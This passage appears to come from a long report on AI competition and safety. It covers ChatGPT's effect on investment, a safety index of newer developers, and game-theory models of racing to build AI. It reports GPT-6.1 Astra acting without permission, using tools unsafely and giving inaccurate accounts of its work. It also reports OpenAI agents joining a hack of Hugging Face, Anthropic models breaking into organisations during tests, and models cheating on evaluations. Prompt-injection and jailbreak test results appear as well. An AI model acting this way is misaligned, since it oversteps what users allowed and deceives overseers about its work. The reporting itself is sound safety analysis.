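On this path, a launch would have to bring investment forward by 15 months to add $10 billion in the first year. A shift that long is hard to believe if GPT-4 was due within four months. Over three years, though, a four-month shift adds about $13 billion, so an estimate of "$10 billion" is hard to interpret unless it states the period it covers.

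The later columns also depend on what happens in the scenario without the launch. If GPT-4 attracts the same attention in that scenario and investment catches up by the end of the first year, the extra investment stays at $1.9 billion. If the launch leads investors to make deals earlier and then fewer later, the extra investment falls back towards zero.

Even a lag that never closes matters less once growth ends. Suppose spending eventually levels off at $100 billion a year. Both paths reach that level, one of them four months sooner, and from then on they are identical. The earlier path has gained four months at $100 billion a year and skipped the first four months of the original path, when investors would have spent $1.9 billion:

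$100 billion × 4/12 − $1.9 billion ≈ $31 billion

The effect is permanent only if the launch changes something that a later launch would not have restored. For example, a company might exist only because its founder was free to start it during a short funding window, such as the one that Moonshot AI's founder described. If Amodei is right that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting, a delay of a few months also determined which company led that market for years afterwards, regardless of the effect on total investment.

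The same method can convert the critic's broader figure into time. If total AI investment was $200–500 billion and growing by 20% a year, an extra $10 billion would put it 1.3 to 3.2 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That is less than the wait for GPT-4, so the two positions are much closer than they looked.

On the illustrative path, launching Claude three months before ChatGPT would have added $1.4 billion of investment in the first year if it had started the rush. Assuming a one-in-three chance of that, the expected increase is less than $0.5 billion. By this measure, the decision to withhold Claude had a much smaller effect on investment than on Anthropic itself.

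### The case for releasing early

OpenAI's launch post presented ChatGPT as part of what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing one system after another, learning how people use and misuse each, and applying the lessons to the next. The broader argument is that the public and governments cannot prepare for a technology they have not seen, and that the eventual release is a larger shock if developers improve their models in private. For example, something that doubles every year grows by 26% in four months of secrecy and becomes four times as large in two years.

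Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to the possibility that advanced AI could be catastrophic, a risk Amodei had worried about for years. Amodei testified about that risk before the US Senate in July 2023. His warnings would presumably have drawn less attention if every developer had kept its chatbot private.

The argument about smaller steps fits ChatGPT less well. OpenAI had followed its own policy of gradual release by selling access to its models since 2020, yet ChatGPT still surprised the public. Even when a developer keeps each increase in capability small, it can hardly predict how much attention a release will draw.

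A launch also helps to pay for the next model. If it brings investment forward by four months, the systems that regulators need to prepare for may arrive sooner as well, and the public gets an earlier warning but has less time to act on it. Releasing early therefore helps only if governments make better use of the warning than investors do. Investors reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. In the 2026 interview, more than three years after the launch, Amodei complained that there was still little public awareness of the risks and that governments had not acted. (He did mention one exception, a California law called SB 53, which requires the largest developers to disclose their safety tests.)

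Participants in the 2023 discussion also disagreed about the politics. Christiano's critic expected regulation to be harder once Google and Microsoft had both committed to AI. Another participant thought large companies might welcome rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

Developers could also show a model to regulators and outside testers without selling it to everyone. This would warn officials without setting off a rush of investment. But most officials took little notice of GPT-3, which anyone could read about, so a private demonstration might not have impressed them either. Companies also have a financial reason to believe in early release, since they earn money from each one. Of the arguments for releasing ChatGPT when OpenAI did, the argument that it would alert governments has the most evidence.

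### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September it said that the model had not met its safety standards (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users had set. It sometimes continued without asking for permission, used outside tools even when that could be unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the article does not name.

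Anthropic had worried in 2022 about how other companies would respond to a launch, which would have been a concern even if Claude had behaved perfectly. OpenAI objected to the model's behaviour. That objection applies however many rivals exist, but the fear of starting a race makes sense only before the race has begun.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra probably had very little effect on investment or entry. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Investors and founders already knew roughly what such systems could do, so there was no large misperception for the new model to correct. Customers who wanted something better could also try a competitor.

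OpenAI also gave up less by withholding its model than Anthropic may have by waiting. OpenAI could keep selling the predecessor, and it hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. A release would have been awkward even without the test results. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was suing the company. These circumstances don't show that the test results were a pretext. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a real trade-off, since a model that always stops to ask permission will leave more work unfinished.

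Today, a company that kept a new kind of product secret to prevent a rush would also need many more competitors to hold back than Anthropic did. Suppose each developer with such a product has a 10% chance of releasing it in any given month, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back for three months is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, with three developers, and 0.9³⁶, or about 2%, with 12.

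## Safety practices of the newer companies

Three of the model developers founded since ChatGPT (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have built models strong enough for outsiders to grade their safety practices alongside those of older companies. They took the last three of nine places in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. If age had nothing to do with the ranking, the three youngest companies would take the bottom three places by chance one time in 84.

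The table uses the index's scores, which are on a scale of 0 to 4.3. The "risk areas" column counts how many of five dangers each company reported testing its flagship model for: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, deception, and manipulation of people.

| Company | Founded | Grade | Safety framework | Risk areas | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
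| Anthropic | before ChatGPT | C+ (2.66) | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| OpenAI | before | C (2.28) | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | before | C (2.01) | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Meta | before | D+ (1.32) | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | before | D− (0.88) | No | 0 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | before | D− (0.87) | No | 0 | None reported |
| xAI | after | F (0.65) | Yes | 4 | None reported |
| DeepSeek | after | F (0.47) | No | 0 | None reported |
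| Mistral | after | F (0.33) | No | 0 | None reported |

Four of the six older companies publish a safety framework, compared with one of the three newcomers. But a company's country explains this difference better than its age does. All five American-owned developers have a framework, and none of the Chinese or French developers does. Outside testing is linked a little more closely to age, since xAI, the American newcomer, reports none. None of the nine companies had independent experts check its safety evaluations, and none ran a trial with human subjects to see whether its flagship model helps people cause harm.

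### How the index is scored

FLI's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, weighing the indicators as they see fit. FLI converts the letters to numbers, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domains. The safety frameworks domain, with 4 indicators, therefore counts as much as the information sharing domain, with 10. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts agreed about Mistral.

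The letter grades make small differences look larger. xAI scored 0.05 points below the 0.7 needed for a D−. A score one full grade higher in a single domain would have added about 0.17 points (1 ÷ 6), enough for a D−.

Answering FLI's questionnaire may also affect a company's score. The five companies that answered have the five highest scores, so the ranking divides companies by whether they answered as neatly as it divides them by age. xAI answered for earlier editions but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering the questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that FLI organised. A low grade may still be fair, since a company that ignores the questionnaire may also ignore safety.

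Mistral, which publishes the weights of its models for anyone to download, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is reasonable for some indicators, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that runs on somebody else's computer. But a developer of open models can still test them for dangerous capabilities and publish the results, and Mistral reported no such tests for its flagship.

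The index mostly measures what companies disclose. FLI cannot verify their claims and has almost no information on some important practices, such as how well they protect their model weights from theft. Relying on disclosure may be unfair to Chinese developers, which deal more with regulators than with the public. However, FLI's summary of Chinese law found no binding national rule on assessing the most extreme risks, so DeepSeek is unlikely to be doing much of this assessment privately for the government.

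### Evidence that depends less on disclosure

Secrecy alone doesn't seem to explain the newcomers' low grades, because they do no better in the "current harms" domain, which relies more on benchmark results and known incidents. Converted back to numbers, the older companies' grades in that domain average about 1.8 and the newcomers' about 0.2, a wider gap than in the overall scores.

One of the benchmarks measures how easily attackers can get an AI agent to break its rules. Lower scores are better, and the models from xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored between 90 and 91, while those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Z.ai scored between 41 and 76. This is the best evidence in the index that the newcomers' products are less safe, because it doesn't depend on what the companies chose to publish. But it is only one test, and across the six tests in the same collection, xAI's Grok averaged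 47, which is better than the 58 for Google's Gemini.

(The index's benchmark tables need some care. Gemini's average of 0.87 on a Stanford safety test seems to leave out a score of 0.00 on one of its five parts. Including it would reduce the average to 0.70.)

Later tests by the startup Gray Swan also gave mixed results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models cheated to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's newest model cheated in 0.8% of cases, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In a test of hidden malicious instructions, an open model from Nvidia, a company founded in 1993, did worst, with attackers compromising it 94.3% of the time. Two Google models other than Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on that test. Results can depend as much on whether a company releases its weights, and on which of its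 models is tested, as on when the company was founded.

### xAI's reports and Grok's failures

xAI has written more about safety than the other two newcomers, though often late. It published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline in May for a revised version, and finished it in August. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and the model's safety report, known as a model card, about six weeks later. Established developers have also been late. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a few weeks after the model became available that spring, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report at all, arguing that it was not a frontier model.

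FLI's experts graded xAI's card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025. It covers four of the five risk areas, as many as OpenAI's, but in much less depth. Its test results take up about three pages, while Anthropic's report for Claude Opus 4.7 has eleven on biological and chemical weapons alone. xAI relied mainly on existing benchmarks, such as questions about laboratory protocols and a set of hacking challenges. Anthropic also had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get dangerous help from its model.

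The more serious weakness is that the results don't lead to a decision about release, which is the purpose of a safety framework. Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor by xAI's own measurements, but the card assigns it no risk level. One of FLI's experts called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company names nobody with the authority to enforce them. The thresholds were also lenient, since the August 2025 framework accepted a model that lied in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4.3 later scored 48.3% on it. OpenAI's model scored 9.9%, but Google's scored 53.8% and would have failed even xAI's standard.

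Grok's public failures had little to do with the dangers described in the model card. In May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. In July, after another change to its instructions, it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler for about 16 hours. Neither failure required an advanced model, and having a second person check each change might have prevented both.

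The worst episode began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X had Grok edit photographs of real people, including minors, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had produced over 11 days. It estimated that 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the sample (23,000 ÷ 4.6 million × 20,000), so chance alone could move it by about 20% either way. Some of the classification was automated, which adds an error that is harder to measure. The scale is not in doubt, though, and it is the main reason xAI failed the domain on current harms despite better benchmark scores than some companies that passed.

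### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

The most detailed official evidence on a newcomer comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST. In 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The American models were GPT-5, a smaller version of it, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

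The centre tried to hijack AI agents in a simulated environment by placing malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on the leading American models. The centre also sent the models plainly malicious requests, using a common trick for getting around safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

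The second result is easier to interpret because it gives both rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% compared with 1% or 60% compared with 5%, and the difference would matter to a business choosing a model.

The tests also had a political purpose. The commerce secretary introduced them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and the centre had been told to look for faults in Chinese models. That is a reason to distrust the choice of tests and the summary more than the measurements. A slightly unfair setup can't explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%. Open weights don't fully explain it either, if gpt-oss was among the models behind the 8%. The centre tested the models without the filters that a careful company would add before offering them to customers.

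The models in these tests are now old. FLI's 2026 figures for DeepSeek's V4 suggest that the gap has narrowed but not closed. On a benchmark of resistance to harmful requests, V4 scored 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.94 for Anthropic's model and 0.99 for OpenAI's.

NIST also reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, which it attributes to the release of R1. The launch therefore probably shifted some activity toward models with weaker safeguards. The size of the shift is unclear because download counts don't measure how much people use the models or the products built on them.

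### Staff, haste and size thresholds

Safety work has a large fixed cost. Testing a model for biological risks takes about the same number of specialists whether it has a million users or a hundred million. If a developer needs 20 people for all its safety testing, they make up 2% of a staff of 1,000 but 40% of a staff of 50. A company that is behind also loses more from a two-month delay, since its model may be out of date by the time testing ends.

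This explanation works for a small laboratory but not for xAI, which is valued at $250 billion. FLI's experts found no sign that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and a company that large would lack one by choice.

The law also requires less of small companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a "large frontier developer" as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Other frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

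New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to have the same thresholds. Illinois' SB 315 also puts its main duties on large frontier developers, apparently with the same cut-off, and adds a yearly outside audit from 2028.

xAI is above the revenue threshold because the income of its affiliates, including X and SpaceX, counts. Most of the other newcomers are probably below it, including Moonshot AI, at about $300 million a year, and Thinking Machines Lab, at a little over $100 million. Mistral's sales in 2025 were probably also under $500 million. Ilya Sutskever's SSI sells nothing.

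DeepSeek was also far below the computing threshold when it released R1. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter (or weight) and each token of training text. R1's base model has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a thirtieth of 10²⁶. Later models will have used more, but an efficient developer can build a capable model and stay below that threshold.

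Revenue is a poor measure of what a neolab can do. A chip of the type most developers used in 2024 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. SSI has raised $8 billion and could pay for more than 50 such runs without becoming a "large" developer. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 suits companies without a product better, because it would have covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, with no minimum revenue.

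These exemptions can't explain why the newcomers did so little before 2026, when established developers had no such legal duties either. They may matter more now if the laws lead the older companies to improve while the newer ones remain exempt. The European Union's rules instead depend on a model's computing power and capabilities, with no revenue threshold. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, though FLI's experts gave little credit for signatures.

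### Companion chatbots

Application companies rarely train large models, so the laws above barely apply to them. The best-documented harms from their products involve companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character.

The analytics company Appfigures counted 337 companion apps worldwide that were active and earning money in August 2025, including 128 that had appeared that year. The large share of new apps may not reflect a surge, because the count leaves out apps that had already closed, and most apps don't last long. If half of all companion apps close within a year, the newest group will always be the largest in the count, even when the same number appear every year.

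No study I know of connects this growth to a particular launch. Replika, one of the best-known companions, came out in 2017, and Character.AI opened to the public about ten weeks before ChatGPT. Later founders may have been copying Character.AI or waiting for models cheap enough to talk to users all day. A study could count new companion apps around each launch and large price cut, and compare them with new apps in similar categories, such as dating or casual games.

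Many users of AI companions are young. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, 72% said they had tried one. The definition was broad and included general chatbots used for company.

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company and Google, and other families brought similar cases. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle several of the lawsuits, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

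OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of a 16-year-old sued it in 2025 over ChatGPT's alleged role in his death, and FLI cites their claim that the company had weakened its safeguards over time. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harm to minors. FLI's experts also mentioned a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. These lawsuits can't show whether a small new app is more dangerous than ChatGPT, because large companies have far more users and would attract more lawsuits even if their products were safer.

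The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and how they earn money from users' attention. Of the seven, only xAI was founded after ChatGPT's release. The choice of companies makes sense if the aim is to reach the most children, but the inquiry will produce very little evidence about the hundreds of small companion apps.

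Newer laws on AI companions apply to companies of any size. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. New York has a similar law, and China introduced rules for human-like chatbots in 2026. Small developers can meet most of these duties cheaply, so there is less reason to exempt them from these laws than from laws on catastrophic risk.

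New model developers can also affect companion apps indirectly. DeepSeek and Mistral release their best models in full, without protection against tampering, so an app developer can remove the safeguards and run them privately. Z.ai, an older company, does the same.

### Cautious newcomers and careless incumbents

Some newcomers say safety is the reason they exist. SSI describes its work as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and says it will keep safety ahead of capabilities. Singh also mentions Conjecture, a startup that has worked on systems designed to reason in ways people can follow and control, and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit looking for safety guarantees that can be checked before anyone uses a system.

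These are statements of intent, and there is little practice to compare them with. SSI has no public model, so it has no model card and is not in FLI's index. FLI grades companies that have released some of the most capable models, which biases the index against newcomers. A young company has to move fast to be included, and one that holds its models back for safety reasons is left out.

Anthropic is the best evidence that a newcomer can be more careful than its rivals. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and it is the youngest of the six older companies in the index and the highest-ranked. Researchers who assumed in 2021 that new developers were less careful would have been wrong about the most important one.

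The established companies also had the most alarming incidents of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was supposed to keep them isolated from one another while it tested their hacking skills. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

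FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so these incidents did not affect the grades. They don't prove that OpenAI and Anthropic are less careful than xAI or DeepSeek. The two companies have some of the models most capable of hacking, test them more, and published what went wrong. A newcomer that monitors its agents less could have had a similar incident without noticing. Still, a published framework and extensive testing did not prevent serious failures, which in these cases happened during the tests.

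The older companies have also weakened their promises. Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version only requires it to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that FLI's experts found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. One expert wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

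Leading companies have also made some improvements. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company, and Anthropic had taken further steps on its own, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*. But the gap between older and newer companies in the index narrows most easily when the leaders' safety practices get worse.

### Composition and behaviour

New developers can lower the average level of safety in two ways. They can be less careful themselves, which changes the composition of the industry, or they can lead existing companies to become less careful, which changes behaviour. Suppose established developers all score 0.7 on some measure of safety. An entrant that scores 0.3 then takes 20% of all activity from them:

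0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The average has fallen by 0.08 although no company has changed. If the established developers then cut corners and drop to 0.6, the average becomes

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

The total fall is 0.16, half from composition and half from behaviour. A rule that holds newcomers to the existing standard would fix the composition half, but only something that binds the established developers would fix the behaviour half.

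The change in the average also depends on whose customers the entrant takes. Suppose half of the original activity belonged to a developer scoring 0.9 and half to one scoring 0.5, so that the average again started at 0.7. It would fall to 0.58 if the entrant took all its customers from the higher-scoring developer, but only to 0.66 if it took them all from the lower-scoring one.

The average safety score also doesn't show whether the total number of tasks has grown. A score of 0.7 can be read as 30 of every 100 tasks being done without proper safeguards. If an entrant with a score of 0.3 takes over 20 of the 100 tasks, the number of unsafe ones rises from 30 to 38 (80 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.7). If it adds 25 new tasks instead, the number rises to 47.5, although the entrant has 20% of the total and the average is 0.62 in both cases. A launch that attracts many new users could therefore increase harm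 even if each company stayed as careful as before.

The index's average score depends partly on which companies it covers. FLI graded Mistral for the first time in 2026, which lowered that year's average from 1.39 for the other eight companies to 1.27 for all nine. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) covered only those eight, so comparing the two editions without Mistral better shows whether the industry's behaviour got worse. Among the eight, the letter grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and Meta's rose.

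## Whether more competitors make AI development less safe

A careful newcomer could still make AI development more dangerous if established companies cut corners to stay ahead of it. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, so the argument rests mainly on game theory and one experiment. The game-theory models mostly find that an extra competitor adds danger, but they make different assumptions about what that competitor contributes.

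### The original racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 80%, instead of the 40% it would have been if the first team had won.

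A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all n teams choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

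s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is

Two teams: 1 − 1/2 = 50%

Five teams: 1 − 1/5 = 80%

Adding a team reduces the harm each team can expect from cutting corners, because each is less likely to win and suffer from its own low standards. It doesn't improve any team's odds of overtaking the others by cutting corners. The risk of disaster also depends on the enmity between teams (e). If e is 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five teams have a 60% chance of disaster.

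Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with e = 1. When µ is 8, the most capable team usually wins, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions.

| What teams know | µ | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% | 80% |
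| Their own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nothing | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 8 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's capability | 8 | 12% | 27% |

Extra teams reduce the danger in only one row, where teams know just their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

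When teams know everyone's capability, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. Suppose e is 1, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, equal to the gap, and the chance of disaster is 70%. A newcomer with a capability of 0.2 doesn't change either number, but one with 0.8 narrows the gap to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

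The model leaves out any harm that a losing team might do, so it poorly describes companies such as DeepSeek, whose AI systems people can misuse even if OpenAI's are better. In the model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, so teams can't respond to what their rivals do.

### Splitting a fixed pool of money

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

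When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race to build AGI even though the expected value of building it is negative. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe. To use invented numbers, suppose winning is worth 10 to a firm if all goes well, every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the probability of a catastrophe is 40% whoever wins.

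Win the race: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

Let a rival win: −0.4 × 20 = −8

Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, each firm would rather be first. This would explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development.

In this model, more money per firm always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra money can make AGI safer because they spend some of it on precautions. Once there are enough firms to make AGI an expected loss, extra money makes it less safe. A launch that attracts ten new developers could therefore be more dangerous than one that brings the same amount of money to two existing developers.

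The result depends on the assumptions that being first is enormously valuable and that money spent on speed can't be spent on safety. But some safety work also makes a product better, since customers want AI agents that follow instructions. The more often safety work does this, the less a firm gains by neglecting it.

### Two firms that share a danger

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm can advance at full speed. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

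Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms do at full speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research would then cost each firm 10 percentage points of profit growth a year. Both would be better off slowing down if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 10% a year.

The two firms may still race, depending on how dangerous the technology is. When the danger is low, only racing lasts. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. When the danger is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing its own behaviour.

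Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release them. Armstrong and colleagues find nearly the opposite, that knowing more about rivals increases the danger. The findings differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, which makes speeding up less attractive.

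The model has only two firms, so it can't show what a third would do. It suggests that a company far behind adds little danger, because the risk depends only on the leader's capability. In the equilibrium with restraint, the trailing firm races to catch up, while the leader may pause.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on the incentive to race. He asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before an AI developer accepted it. With N developers, this hurdle is

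N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at 0.5 for three developers:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of the hurdle. Another 0.5 points come from each developer ignoring the danger it creates for the other two, and the remaining 7.5 from competition for the prize. If one rule bound all three developers, the hurdle would be only 0.25%. One of them would win the prize anyway, so the group would gain nothing by hurrying.

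The next table shows what this means for the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
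| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. That choice makes the prize account for whatever impatience and the shared danger do not explain, so the 7.5 points are not independent evidence of the prize's importance.

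The prize's share of the extra risk also depends on which problem is removed first. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the shared-danger problem closes only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the figures are 69% and 20%.

In Gan's model, unlike that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each new developer brings its own computing power, so the others don't have less. In the main version, adding a developer raises the industry's total risk only if it changes how fast the developers work. When Gan lets each newcomer add its own risk, developers sometimes slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five developers. This is stronger evidence that risk rises with the number of developers than of how much it rises.

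The two models also differ on whether a cautious competitor slows the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm can credibly commit to caution, and see a case for a public AI project that puts safety first. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. If one of the three developers in his baseline cuts capability research to the level of the common rule, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if the rule bound all three. By this estimate, a company worried about starting a race, as Anthropic was in 2022, could do little on its own to reduce the risk from a race that had already begun.

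### An experiment with pairs of players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play rival companies. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants recruited online and matched in pairs. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

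Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. Races averaged 9.6 rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level. But a winner (or a player who tied) could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

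These rules reward a little risk much more than a lot of it. Against an opponent who always plays safe for nine rounds, with a maximum risk of 90%, the expected payoffs are

No unsafe choices: 50 + 9 = 59 points

One unsafe choice: (100 + 10.4) × 0.90 ≈ 99 points

Nine unsafe choices: (100 + 21.6) × 0.10 ≈ 12 points

The data supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices.

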